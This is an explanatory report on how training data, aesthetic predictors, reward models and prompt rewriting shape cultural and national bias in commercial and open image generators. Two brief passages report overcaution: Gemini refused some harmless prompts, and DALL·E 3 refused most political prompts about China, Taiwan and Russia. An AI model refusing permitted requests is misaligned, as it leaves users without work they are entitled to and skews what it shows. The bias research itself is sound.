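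Suppose 100 real photographs of cars in a country show 40 hatchbacks, 30 taxis, 20 vans and 10 battered sedans. If a generator draws 100 convincing battered sedans, its precision is 100%, because every picture resembles a real photograph. Its recall is 10%, because its pictures resemble only 10 of the 100 photographs.

The researchers measured precision and recall for Stable Diffusion v1.3, which was trained on LAION-2B-en. They generated 250 pictures for each subject in each country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with training pictures of the same subject and country. To make the comparison fairer, they used only training pictures with short captions. Precision was moderate to high on every continent, while recall was close to zero. On average, the training pictures also scored 2.7 times as high for variety as the generated ones.

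The generator mostly produced a few kinds of picture and left out nearly everything else in its training data. Its Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, although the training data included many kinds of Indian car. The variety was therefore present in the data, and the flattening happened later. One possible cause is the step that strengthens the prompt's influence, which is known to reduce variety. If so, a developer who only added more pictures of India could still get much the same dilapidated cars.

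The generator may have learned more about the country than its near-zero recall suggests. How near a picture must be to a generated one to count as "close" depends on how far apart the generated pictures are. A very uniform set therefore covers a tiny area, and its recall will be close to zero almost automatically. The generated pictures were also often close-ups, while web pictures show cars and kitchens in many settings. The researchers acknowledge that more detailed prompts might reduce the gap. Stable Diffusion v1.3 is also an early generator, though Basu and colleagues' results in *GeoDiv* suggest that later open generators have not become more varied.

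### The captions that name no place

All the country figures leave out more than half of the data because no place could be identified from the captions. The share of captions with no identifiable place was 55.1% in Re-LAION2B-en, 57.6% in DataComp1B and 58.0% in Conceptual Captions. In Re-LAION2B-en, this share was much higher for kitchens (83.0%), living rooms (84.8%) and wedding dresses (85.9%) than for hotels (16.8%).

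About 17% of the kitchen captions name a place, and 57.2% of those places are in North America, so roughly 10% of all the kitchens are known to be North American. The true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the kitchens without a named place are North American, to 93%, if all of them are. For hotels, the range is much narrower, from 27% to 44%.

A generator may learn its defaults from these missing captions. The prompt "a kitchen" names no place, so it resembles a caption such as "Kitchen and dining space" more than one that mentions Calgary. As with weddings, an American has little reason to label a kitchen "American", so images whose captions name no place could be American even more often than images whose captions name one.

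The closest evidence concerns gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images were women. The figure was 40% where the caption mentioned gender and 10% where it did not. When asked for an engineer with no gender specified, the generator drew women 10% of the time, matching the training images whose captions left gender out.

Captions often mention that an engineer is a woman because the writer considers it unusual, but they may name places for a different reason. For houses and hotels, advertising is probably a more common reason to name a place than foreignness is. Captions often mention a town because someone is selling a house there, and the Calgary supplier named Calgary to attract local customers.

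Seshadri and colleagues also give an example involving nationality. Training captions containing "president" covered many kinds of president, including the heads of a business association and a cricket board. When asked for a president, Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader, often an American one. Among the training captions closest in wording to the prompt was "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". The argument predicts American pictures like this one, whose captions don't need to mention the United States, although the researchers chose the examples by hand and presidents are a special case.

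Nguyen and colleagues found that pictures with English captions differed measurably from those with captions in other languages, even after translation. Stoves, for example, looked very different in the two groups. The language of a caption can therefore indicate culture even when the caption names no place, and a developer who keeps only English captions changes what a model associates with the word "stove".

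The 2023 ratings also suggest that captions naming a place are an incomplete guide to where training images come from. The United States and Britain were the two most common countries in all three English collections, but British participants rated the default pictures much lower than Americans did. The mismatch could come from images whose captions name no place, or from differences in how people use a rating scale.

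Some captions that don't name a place may not reflect daily life in any society. *What's In My Big Data?* found that "for sale" was among the most common phrases in LAION-2B-en. *Where Do Images Come From?* gives examples of captions without a location, including captions for stock photographs, a computer-made illustration of a hotel reception and an apartment for rent at $3,285. The price suggests North America, but the illustration could come from anywhere. Such material fits the earlier suggestion that generators learn the conventions of advertising.

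No one has yet measured where the pictures without a known location come from. They probably come disproportionately from English-speaking countries, because their captions are in English and most of the pages they appear on are hosted in those countries. It is unknown whether this skew is stronger or weaker than among pictures with known locations. For pictures of kitchens and living rooms, the difference could completely change the answer to where they come from.

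### What developers disclose

Researchers can examine LAION and DataComp because both are open. The companies behind the leading commercial generators publish much less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which documents the company's September 2026 generator, has one paragraph on training data. It lists three sources: publicly available material from the internet, material from partner organizations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or create. It also describes filters for quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not give any countries, languages or proportions.

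Google's documents for its image generators are even briefer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers Nano Banana 2, and *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* each refer readers to the card for the general-purpose model on which the generator is based. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an earlier generator, describes the training set as "images, text, and associated annotations". These cards predate Nano Banana 2.1, which Google built on the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's new image model Nano Banana 2.1 generates better images* (2026).

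The 48.0% figure for the United States, Britain and Canada therefore can't be applied to current commercial generators. Their developers probably use some of the same web pages, but OpenAI's partners and users may supply pictures from a quite different mix of countries.

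## Whose taste decides which images are kept and preferred?

The country figures above describe the captioned pictures that developers can collect. Developers then use aesthetic predictors and reward models, which reflect the taste of particular raters, to filter these pictures and later to tune the generator.

### How an aesthetic predictor works

The best-documented aesthetic predictor is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, built by Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded the organization behind the LAION collections. As Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it, the method has three steps:

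1. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and look.
2. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total comes close to the ratings people gave when asked how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10.
3. The developer chooses a cut-off and keeps the pictures that score at least that much.

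Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion pictures with English captions this way. A cut-off of 5 left 600 million, 6 left 12 million, and 6.5 left 625,000, or about one in 3,800. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version on the pictures that scored 5 or more.

Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images, but it now does this badly. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected ratings of about 5,000 images made with FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. Given two images, the predictor correctly picked the one a person had rated higher 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The predictor therefore matters mainly because of the images it removed from training sets.

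### What the predictor scores highly

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on three collections. For the first, about 1.2 billion LAION pictures that scored at least 4.5, they compared the captions of pictures above and below 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were overrepresented among the high scorers, while those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more common than expected, and mentions of Jews and Muslims less common.

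Captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than ones that mentioned European people, but this is weak evidence against a Western bias because captions are a poor guide to which pictures show Europeans. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention whiteness in a caption. The word "white" can also describe a dress or a wall. A cut-off of 6.5 is also much stricter than the one used for Stable Diffusion, so the results apply more to the small sets that researchers use for fine-tuning.

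The second collection was 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
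| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The predictor gave no African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work a score of 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it has an "imperial gaze", meaning that its scores reflect white, Western tastes. They also offer another explanation, that it gives higher scores to flat pictures of recognizable things.

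### Western, or flat and realistic?

The second explanation fits the museum scores better. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania (4.72 and 4.71). Only 12 of the 37,709 European objects reached 6. At that rate, we would expect about two of the 6,191 African, American and Oceanian works to reach it, so finding none is weak evidence of a bias against those places. Islamic works reached 6 more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts did. Greek and Roman art, which Europeans have long treated as the foundation of their tradition, had the lowest median of all 19 departments. The department has many vases and statues, and a photograph of a vase on a plain background looks more like a catalog entry than a landscape.

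The third collection, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, supports the same conclusion. It contains 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists, so a preference for Western art can't explain the large differences in their scores. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes scored highest, and abstract paintings lowest. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

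The Japanese results are harder to explain. Sixty of the museum's 177 top-scoring images were Japanese woodblock prints, and 55 of the 177 were by two artists, Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige. Both are known for landscapes, which the predictor also scored highly in Western art, but woodblock prints are not especially realistic. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect a long Western fascination with "eastern" art. The Asian Art department had exactly 60 images above the cut-off, so none of its Chinese or Indian works seem to have reached it. This is consistent with the scores reflecting what Western viewers know and like, although nobody has compared Japanese and Chinese landscapes directly.

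The predictor's preference is therefore better described as one for flat, realistic pictures than for Western art, but it can still harm some cultures more than others. In 15 of the 19 departments, the median score was below 5, so the cut-off used for Stable Diffusion would remove more than half of their images. A tradition known mainly for carving, weaving or calligraphy would lose more of its art than one known for oil painting.

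We can also learn little from the museum results about everyday photographs, which are nearly all flat and realistic. *Exposing Blindspots* provides some evidence on generated ones. It repeatedly edited pictures to represent six countries, and the aesthetic scores were highest for Kenya and the United States and lowest for Nigeria, so they did not split Western countries from the rest. The wildlife that generators tend to add to pictures of Kenya may have raised its scores. The scores also often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when human ratings had fallen to 1.0, so a picture can lose much of its cultural content and still score about the same.

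### Whose ratings trained the predictor?

The predictor learned from three sets of ratings. About 60% of the images were photographs that researchers copied in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language competition site. They had an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were logos and similar images, rated by 18 LAION volunteers.

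The documentation for the AI-generated set describes its participants as "largely WEIRD" and cautions that their preferences are not universal. It says they probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, but the compiler did not survey them. Taylor and colleagues infer that the photographers were mostly Western too, because the site was in English and most internet users at the time were in Western countries. The site's language is better evidence than where internet users lived, since China had more of them than the United States by 2012, so "English-speaking" is a safer label for the photographers than "Western".

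Schuhmann also lost information by combining the ratings. Members of the photography site scored pictures on how well they suited a theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to score lower. Unconventional photographs divided opinion, but the predictor learned only the average score, so it treats a picture that half the voters loved and half disliked like one that everybody found mediocre.

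Schuhmann also used his own taste to choose between versions of the model and to decide how to combine the three sets. He chose a simple model because its rankings looked best to him, although some more complex ones predicted the ratings slightly better. But the weights came from other people's ratings, including more than 50 million from the photography site, so Taylor and colleagues go too far when they conclude from his choices that the predictor reflects the taste of one Western man.

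A narrow group of raters matters only if other people would have rated the images differently. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked online workers to rate pictures of buildings and found that the workers' region made no difference to how much they liked the pictures. The samples were small, and people who agree about buildings may still disagree about wedding clothes or faces.

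*Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that what AI models learn about beauty is not just a Western ideal. Different models, including ChineseCLIP, which was trained almost entirely on data from China, represent attractive pictures more similarly than unattractive ones. But this argument concerns the embedding, the first of the predictor's three steps. The ratings enter at the second step, where the same embeddings could produce quite different scores if the raters had different tastes.

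### How preference tuning can narrow the images

Unlike the LAION predictor, reward models such as PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series usually take the prompt into account when they score a picture. Developers use these models to tune generators, rank their outputs, filter training data and compare one generator with another, as Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues note in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026).

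A common formula for the probability that people prefer image A to image B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose that, for the prompt "a wedding", 60% of raters choose a white gown and 40% a red sari. The reward model then learns to score the gown about 0.41 higher, because that difference gives P = .6. A generator tuned only to get the highest score would draw the gown every time. A modest majority among the raters would become a complete absence of saris.

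To prevent this, developers often penalize the generator for moving too far from its original behavior. In the standard version, tuning multiplies the odds of a gown by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original generator drew gowns and saris equally often, a β of 1 would give 60% gowns, matching the raters' preferences, and a β of 0.1 would give 98%. The variety that remains therefore depends on the developer's settings as well as on the raters.

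Maerten and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they used reward models to improve prompts. A language model proposed 20 versions of a prompt, the reward model scored the resulting images, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. With two general-purpose reward models, the images drifted toward the same oversaturated "AI look". People preferred the original images, so the new images did not suit even average taste.

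Reward models can also favor conventionally attractive images over ones that better match the user's request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) found this in *Position* when they asked for deliberately unattractive images, such as ones with clashing colors or poor lighting. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images typically score 10 to 15. As with Picasso and the aesthetic predictor, a famous Western work scored poorly because it was unconventional.

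### Do reward models favor White people?

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether raising an image's score changes the person in it. They began with a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and searched for random noise that would make the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the generator. Software classified the person before and after by comparing the image with portraits of people who had reported their own race.

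Raising the images' HPS scores turned 89.2% of the non-White people into White people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, which is not trained on human preferences. People who started out White nearly always stayed White. The reward models themselves probably caused much of the change, because non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers lowered the scores instead. Drift back toward the generator's default could also have contributed, since the researchers had deliberately searched for noise that produced less common results.

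In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent pattern. White people were the most preferred group in two large sets of human choices (43% and 40%), although these shares may partly reflect how often the generators drew White people. Reward models trained on such choices did not share a clear preference for White people. HPSv2.0 slightly favored Middle Eastern people, HPSv2.1 Latino people, and PickScore East Asian people.

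Cai and colleagues then tuned a video generator with each reward model. On their measure of overrepresentation, where 0 means none, the original generator scored .64 for White people. The score fell to .37 with HPSv2.0 and .43 with HPSv2.1, but rose to .68 with PickScore. But overall ethnic diversity also fell with both HPS models, so tuning can reduce the overrepresentation of White people without making the videos more diverse.

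The studies used different images and methods, which may explain why they disagree about HPS. Adjusting the noise for a single image may also change it much more than ordinary tuning would. Together, the studies show that reward models can change who appears in images, but not that preference tuning always makes the people whiter.

Raters' ideas of beauty may contribute to the bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told 47 people that they were ranking AI-generated faces, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the others, even when asked to judge only image quality. The researchers also used software to change one feature at a time in photographs of celebrities. Attractiveness had the strongest link with the scores of four of the five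 preference models, while the LAION predictor's scores were most strongly linked with blond hair, though the correlation was only .37.

ImageReward was the exception among the preference models. Its raters had judged whether images matched the text, looked faithful and were harmless, while raters for Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, just clicked the image they preferred. Yet ImageReward was one of the two models that most often turned people White in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test. Asking raters about quality may reduce the influence of attractiveness, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will treat ethnic groups equally.

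### Where do the raters live?

There is little evidence about who rated the images in the largest preference sets. Maerten and colleagues list the number of raters for many of them, but the general-purpose sets lack the personal details needed to compare groups. Pick-a-Pic's choices came from about 5,000 users of a public website. The second HPS set has about 798,000 choices from only 57 people, an average of 14,000 each. It is unsafe to assume that these raters are Western. The second HPS set came from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and ImageReward from Tsinghua University in Beijing, although a team's raters may live elsewhere.

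Age is better documented. Guo and colleagues report that 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. Raters also had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. If people from different cultures disagreed about a pair, this filter would tend to remove it. Recruiting raters from more countries would then make little difference, because the model would still learn only from the choices they agreed on.

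*CulturalFrames*, by contrast, recruited raters by country. It had 390 in total, with between 25 (Japan) and 83 (South Africa) per country. About 78% of the Chilean raters were men, compared with 32% of the Chinese raters, so a difference between two countries' ratings is not necessarily cultural.

### A reward model for unstated cultural expectations

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* uses those ratings to train a reward model that scores image details the prompt doesn't specify. The researchers paired images made from the same prompt and removed the roughly 9% of pairs whose human scores were too close to each other. They used about 70% of the remaining 3,323 pairs for training and 15% for the final test.

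The model is a fairly small vision-language model with two additions. A fixed instruction tells it to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. A final component then looks back at early, detailed information about the picture before producing the score, because small objects such as utensils can get lost in later processing. This is how often each judge chose the same image as the human raters:

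| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| Cultural reward model | 83.5% |

The test set had about 500 pairs, so the lead over VQAScore is roughly 33 pairs. The comparison also favors the new model because only it had trained on pairs from the same benchmark. Without the cultural instruction, its accuracy fell to 74.7%, below VQAScore's. The researchers removed the instruction only after training, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of this drop. Without the component that refers back to the picture, accuracy was 81.1%.

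This is useful progress because general-purpose measures often failed to match the human judgments in *CulturalFrames*. The model also takes 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore, which matters because tuning a generator can require a very large number of scores. But the researchers have not yet tuned a generator with it, so we don't know whether it would improve the images.

Tuning a generator on these scores could even increase flattening. The paper gives chopsticks as an example of what people may expect at a Chinese meal. If pictures with chopsticks usually score higher, a heavily tuned generator could put them in every Chinese meal, including ones that people eat with a spoon or their hands. The researchers say they accept variation within a culture, but scoring each picture separately doesn't reward the generator for varying its images. A developer could reduce this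 risk by also rewarding variety across a set of images.

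## What does automatic prompt revision add?

Filtering and preference tuning shape a generator before anyone uses it. Prompt revision happens during use, when a language model expands each user's request before the generator receives it. If the expanded prompt adds a picket fence or a snowy forest, the image will probably include one, even if the original request would not have produced it.

### Why companies rewrite prompts

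One reason for revising prompts automatically is technical. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained DALL·E 3. Web captions tend to leave out things people take for granted, such as the sink in a kitchen, and some have little to do with the picture. The team therefore built a captioning model to describe the training pictures at length, and its descriptions made up 95% of DALL·E 3's training captions. But a generator trained on long captions tends to do worse with short prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand them.

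Automatic prompt revision made DALL·E 3's pictures more accurate. On a standard set of prompts, a vision-language model rated 70.4% of the pictures correct when the generator received the short prompts, and 81.0% when it received GPT-4's longer versions. In both cases, the vision-language model compared the picture with the original short prompt.

The instructions to GPT-4 asked for descriptions of 15 to 80 words and gave no guidance on culture. In one of their examples, "a man holding a sword" became a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, though the request didn't call for pale skin or a forest. When Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* tested DALL·E 3 in 2024, "generate a banana" became a ripe, yellow, unpeeled banana on a white background, although a cook in Uganda might have had a green one in mind. The language model most likely draws such details from its own associations.

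DALL·E 3's training also complicates the earlier argument that caption writers leave out what they consider usual, because software wrote most of the captions. Betker and colleagues do not report how often the software named a place or culture.

Companies also rewrite prompts to enforce their rules. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects in generic terms. To make the pictures more diverse, it also adds details about the people in them.

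### From DALL·E 2 to the Gemini pause

In July 2022, before DALL·E 3, OpenAI introduced a technique to diversify the pictures generated from prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It said only that the technique worked "at the system level", so we don't know whether OpenAI was already rewriting prompts.

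OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 3. In a trial with early users, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, and the company noted a "tendency toward taking a Western point-of-view". It responded by changing ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts would describe a wider range of people.

OpenAI tested several versions of this fix and scored how well the rewritten prompts met its goals. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting by another language model raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version achieved about one-fifth of the improvement OpenAI had measured.

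OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Added words could also affect more than the person they described. One test used a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Describing the man as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African did not change her in the same way.

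Google had a more public failure. In February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini app, then suspended images of people about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce a range of people because Gemini had users all over the world. But its tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, such as those about particular historical settings. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

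According to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had offended users and shown bias. That August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer generator, Imagen 3, first for paying users and starting in English.

Raghavan blamed "tuning" and did not mention prompt rewriting. Hidden instructions to vary people's ethnicity could have caused the failure, but Google's statement does not confirm this. The episode still shows why it is risky to infer training data from finished pictures, because someone who looked only at Gemini's pictures from that month could easily have overestimated the diversity of its training set.

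Both companies were mainly trying to vary who appears in a picture, which leaves many other defaults in place. When researchers later gave DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family", the rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children having a picnic in a park, with sandwiches, lemonade and a checked blanket. The revision made the family ethnically varied but gave them an outing that could come from an American advertisement.

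### What users can see

Companies give developers who connect their own software to a generator more access to revised prompts than they typically give ordinary users. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, a language model automatically revises prompts for the company's current generators, including GPT Image 2, and developers can read the result. The guide's example is a prompt for an image of a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised version specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming.

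Developers can sometimes turn rewriting off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a switch for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, but rewriting is on by default, and Google warns that pictures may be worse without it. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers who used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft could read the rewrites but not prevent them. Microsoft retired that version in March 2026. Around the same time, xAI stopped returning its rewritten prompts, so researchers can no longer examine them.

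### How an audit measured the rewrites

A September 2026 audit used this access to study prompt revision separately from the pictures. The researchers wrote 280 short English descriptions of people and situations, such as "a lawyer" and "a party", that named no place. They then made 31 more versions of each, and each version named a place and was written in a language used there. For example, they asked for a lawyer in Finland once in Finnish and once in Swedish. This gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

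They sent the prompts to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, and collected the rewritten versions. These are some of the details that the rewrites added:

| Request | System | Added details |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL·E 3 | Sydney Opera House, a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL·E 3 | The Nile, with pyramids in the background |
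| A lawyer in Finland | GPT Image 1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings, a Finnish flag motif |
| A party in Ukraine | GPT Image 1.5 | Embroidered shirts, yellow and blue ribbons |
| A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Imagen 4 | An embroidered silk kaftan, ornate tilework, lanterns |

The first of the audit's two main measures is a markedness score, which captures how much a rewrite changes when the prompt names a place. Software turns each rewrite into an embedding, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings:

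markedness = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here, a is the embedding of the rewrite for a named place, and b is the embedding of the rewrite for the same situation in English with no place named. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two, one for legal work and one for local detail. The rewrite of "a lawyer" might be (1, 0), "a lawyer in the United States" (4, 3) and "a lawyer in Finland" (3, 4). Their cosine similarities to the rewrite of "a lawyer" would be .8 for the United States and .6 for Finland, so the United States would score .2 and Finland .4.

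A high score is not necessarily bad, because a picture of Finland should differ from a picture of nowhere in particular. The second measure, a flattening score, therefore tests whether the rewriter keeps using the same few words for a place. It is the mean of two shares:

- **Term prevalence** is the share of the words in a place's rewrites that are distinctive, meaning much more typical of that place than of the others. The researchers first removed the names of countries, cities and languages.
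- **Term spread** is the share of a place's rewrites in which its ten most distinctive words appear.

Suppose 18% of the words in the Swiss rewrites are distinctive, and the ten most common of these appear in 85% of the rewrites. The flattening score is (.18 + .85) / 2, or about .52. If another place had 30% distinctive words but its top ten appeared in half of the rewrites, it would score .40. The second place has more vocabulary of its own, but the rewriter uses it in fewer of the rewrites.

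### Which places the rewriters mark and flatten

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, with scores from .21 to .31. Britain came next (.24 to .35), followed by Germany and then a broad group of European and East Asian places. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, was among the most marked, reaching .47 in DALL·E 3. Places in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high.

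The places ranked differently on flattening. Finland with Swedish prompts reached .55 in GPT Image 1.5, and Switzerland scored above .48 in every system with German, French or Italian prompts. The rewriters used few distinctive words for these places but repeated them in almost every prompt. They added snow, pine and birch for Finland, even in prompts about politics or advertising, and the Alps and chalets for Switzerland. The United States, Germany and Romania were the least flattened. Some Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening.

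The flattening score measures repetition, not how misleading the words are. Rewriters can add snow to almost any outdoor scene, but they can add a kurta, a long South Asian shirt, only if there is someone to wear it. Places that the rewriters associate with weather and landscape may therefore score higher than places they associate with clothes or food. An Egyptian might object more to a pyramid behind every jogger than a Finn would to snow behind every lawyer, but the score does not capture that difference.

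The three systems ranked places in a broadly similar order. Their rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from .57 to .67 for markedness and from .60 to .67 for flattening, so any two systems ranked roughly 80% of the pairs of places the same way. But OpenAI made two of the systems and Google made the other, so other companies' rewriters may behave differently.

Some of DALL·E 3's results are also missing because it refused the prompts. It refused 72% of political prompts about China, 66% about Taiwan and 50% about Russia, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Such refusals can keep a country's politics out of a generator's pictures, no matter how many pictures of those politics were in the training set.

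### Do the rewrites change the pictures?

The audit compared the rewritten prompts with a vision-language model's descriptions of the commercial systems' pictures. More heavily marked prompts tended to accompany more heavily marked pictures, with correlations of .27 for DALL·E 3, .28 for GPT Image 1.5 and .50 for Imagen 4. Depending on the system, an average of 33% to 46% of a place's most distinctive visual terms were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts for that place. This overlap cannot show that the rewrites caused those features to appear, because a generator might have drawn pyramids for Egypt anyway.

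The researchers therefore ran an experiment with two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, FLUX.2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each generated pictures from the original prompts and from GPT Image 1.5's rewrites of them. Since the generator stayed the same, a consistent difference between the two sets must come from the text. The table gives the median markedness of the pictures, which the researchers calculated from written descriptions of them.

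| Country | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .60 | .65 | .53 | .63 |
| United Kingdom | .65 | .71 | .59 | .70 |
| Australia | .69 | .71 | .58 | .66 |
| India | .78 | .78 | .69 | .74 |

Markedness rose significantly in every case except India with Stable Diffusion XL. Flattening rose for every country with both generators, and it rose most for Britain, by 34% with Stable Diffusion XL and 52% with FLUX.2. Some flattening scores for pictures are above 1, which is impossible for a mean of two shares. The researchers seem to have added the two shares instead of averaging them, so these scores are not comparable with the ones for text.

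The effect is easier to see in individual words. Descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures mentioned a Union Jack 12% of the time with the original prompts and 40% with the rewrites. Mentions of rain rose from 0% to 9% in the British pictures, and mentions of desert rose from 0% to 14% in the Australian ones. "Suburban" rose from 2% to 13% in the American ones, so the rewriter added clichés about the United States too.

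India was a partial exception because the open generators already drew it with strong cultural signs. Without rewriting, FLUX.2's pictures included bindis (marks worn on the forehead), dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. The rewrites added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Descriptions of Stable Diffusion XL's Indian pictures mentioned unpaved surfaces 7% of the time with the original prompts and never with the rewrites. This may have been an improvement, since generators tend to make India look poor.

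The experiment is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotypes, but it doesn't establish the audit's conclusion that they mostly come from rewriting. It covers four countries, uses only English prompts, and tests one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model that the researchers chose partly for its low cost. A larger model might write less clichéd descriptions. In the commercial systems, more than half of the distinctive visual terms were not among the most distinctive words in the rewrites, so the image generators probably supplied many of them.

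### Is it the place or the language?

The markedness score compares every rewrite with an English baseline, but only four of the 31 versions were in English. The other 27 differ from the baseline in both place and language. Language may therefore partly explain why the United States and Britain, whose prompts were in English, score low and Finland scores high.

Translation could add to the problem. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewrite in English, whatever the language of the request. GPT Image 1.5 returned some in the original language, and the researchers used software to translate these into English. GPT Image 1.5's distinctive words for China included stray words such as "information" and "locate", probably because of translation errors.

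DALL·E 3's word choices seem to depend more on the place than on the language of the prompt. Finnish and Swedish prompts shared nine of the ten most distinctive words for Finland, and English and Hindi prompts shared nine of ten for India. If the prompt's language determined most of the vocabulary, these lists should differ much more. The overlap is better evidence about flattening than about markedness, which depends on the whole text of a rewrite.

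The researchers also ran a case study on Switzerland to separate the two effects. The open generators drew the 280 situations under three conditions:

1. The prompt was in German, French or Italian, with no rewriting.
2. The prompt was in English with "in Switzerland" added, again with no rewriting.
3. The prompt was GPT Image 1.5's rewrite of the English version.

The first and second conditions differ only in language, and the second and third differ only in rewriting. The researchers attributed a median distance of .78 to rewriting alone for Stable Diffusion XL and .69 for FLUX.2. With the change of language included, the distances were .85 to .89 for Stable Diffusion XL and .71 to .75 for FLUX.2. Rewriting also added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while the change of language mostly added words unrelated to Switzerland, such as "billboard".

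The case study makes it unlikely that language explains everything, but its distances probably exaggerate the cultural effect of rewriting. The researchers measured the distances from pictures made with unrevised prompts. Any rewrite adds detail, such as lighting or furniture, which would move a picture away from that baseline even if none of the detail were Swiss. The lederhosen and fondue are better evidence of a cultural effect than the distances are.

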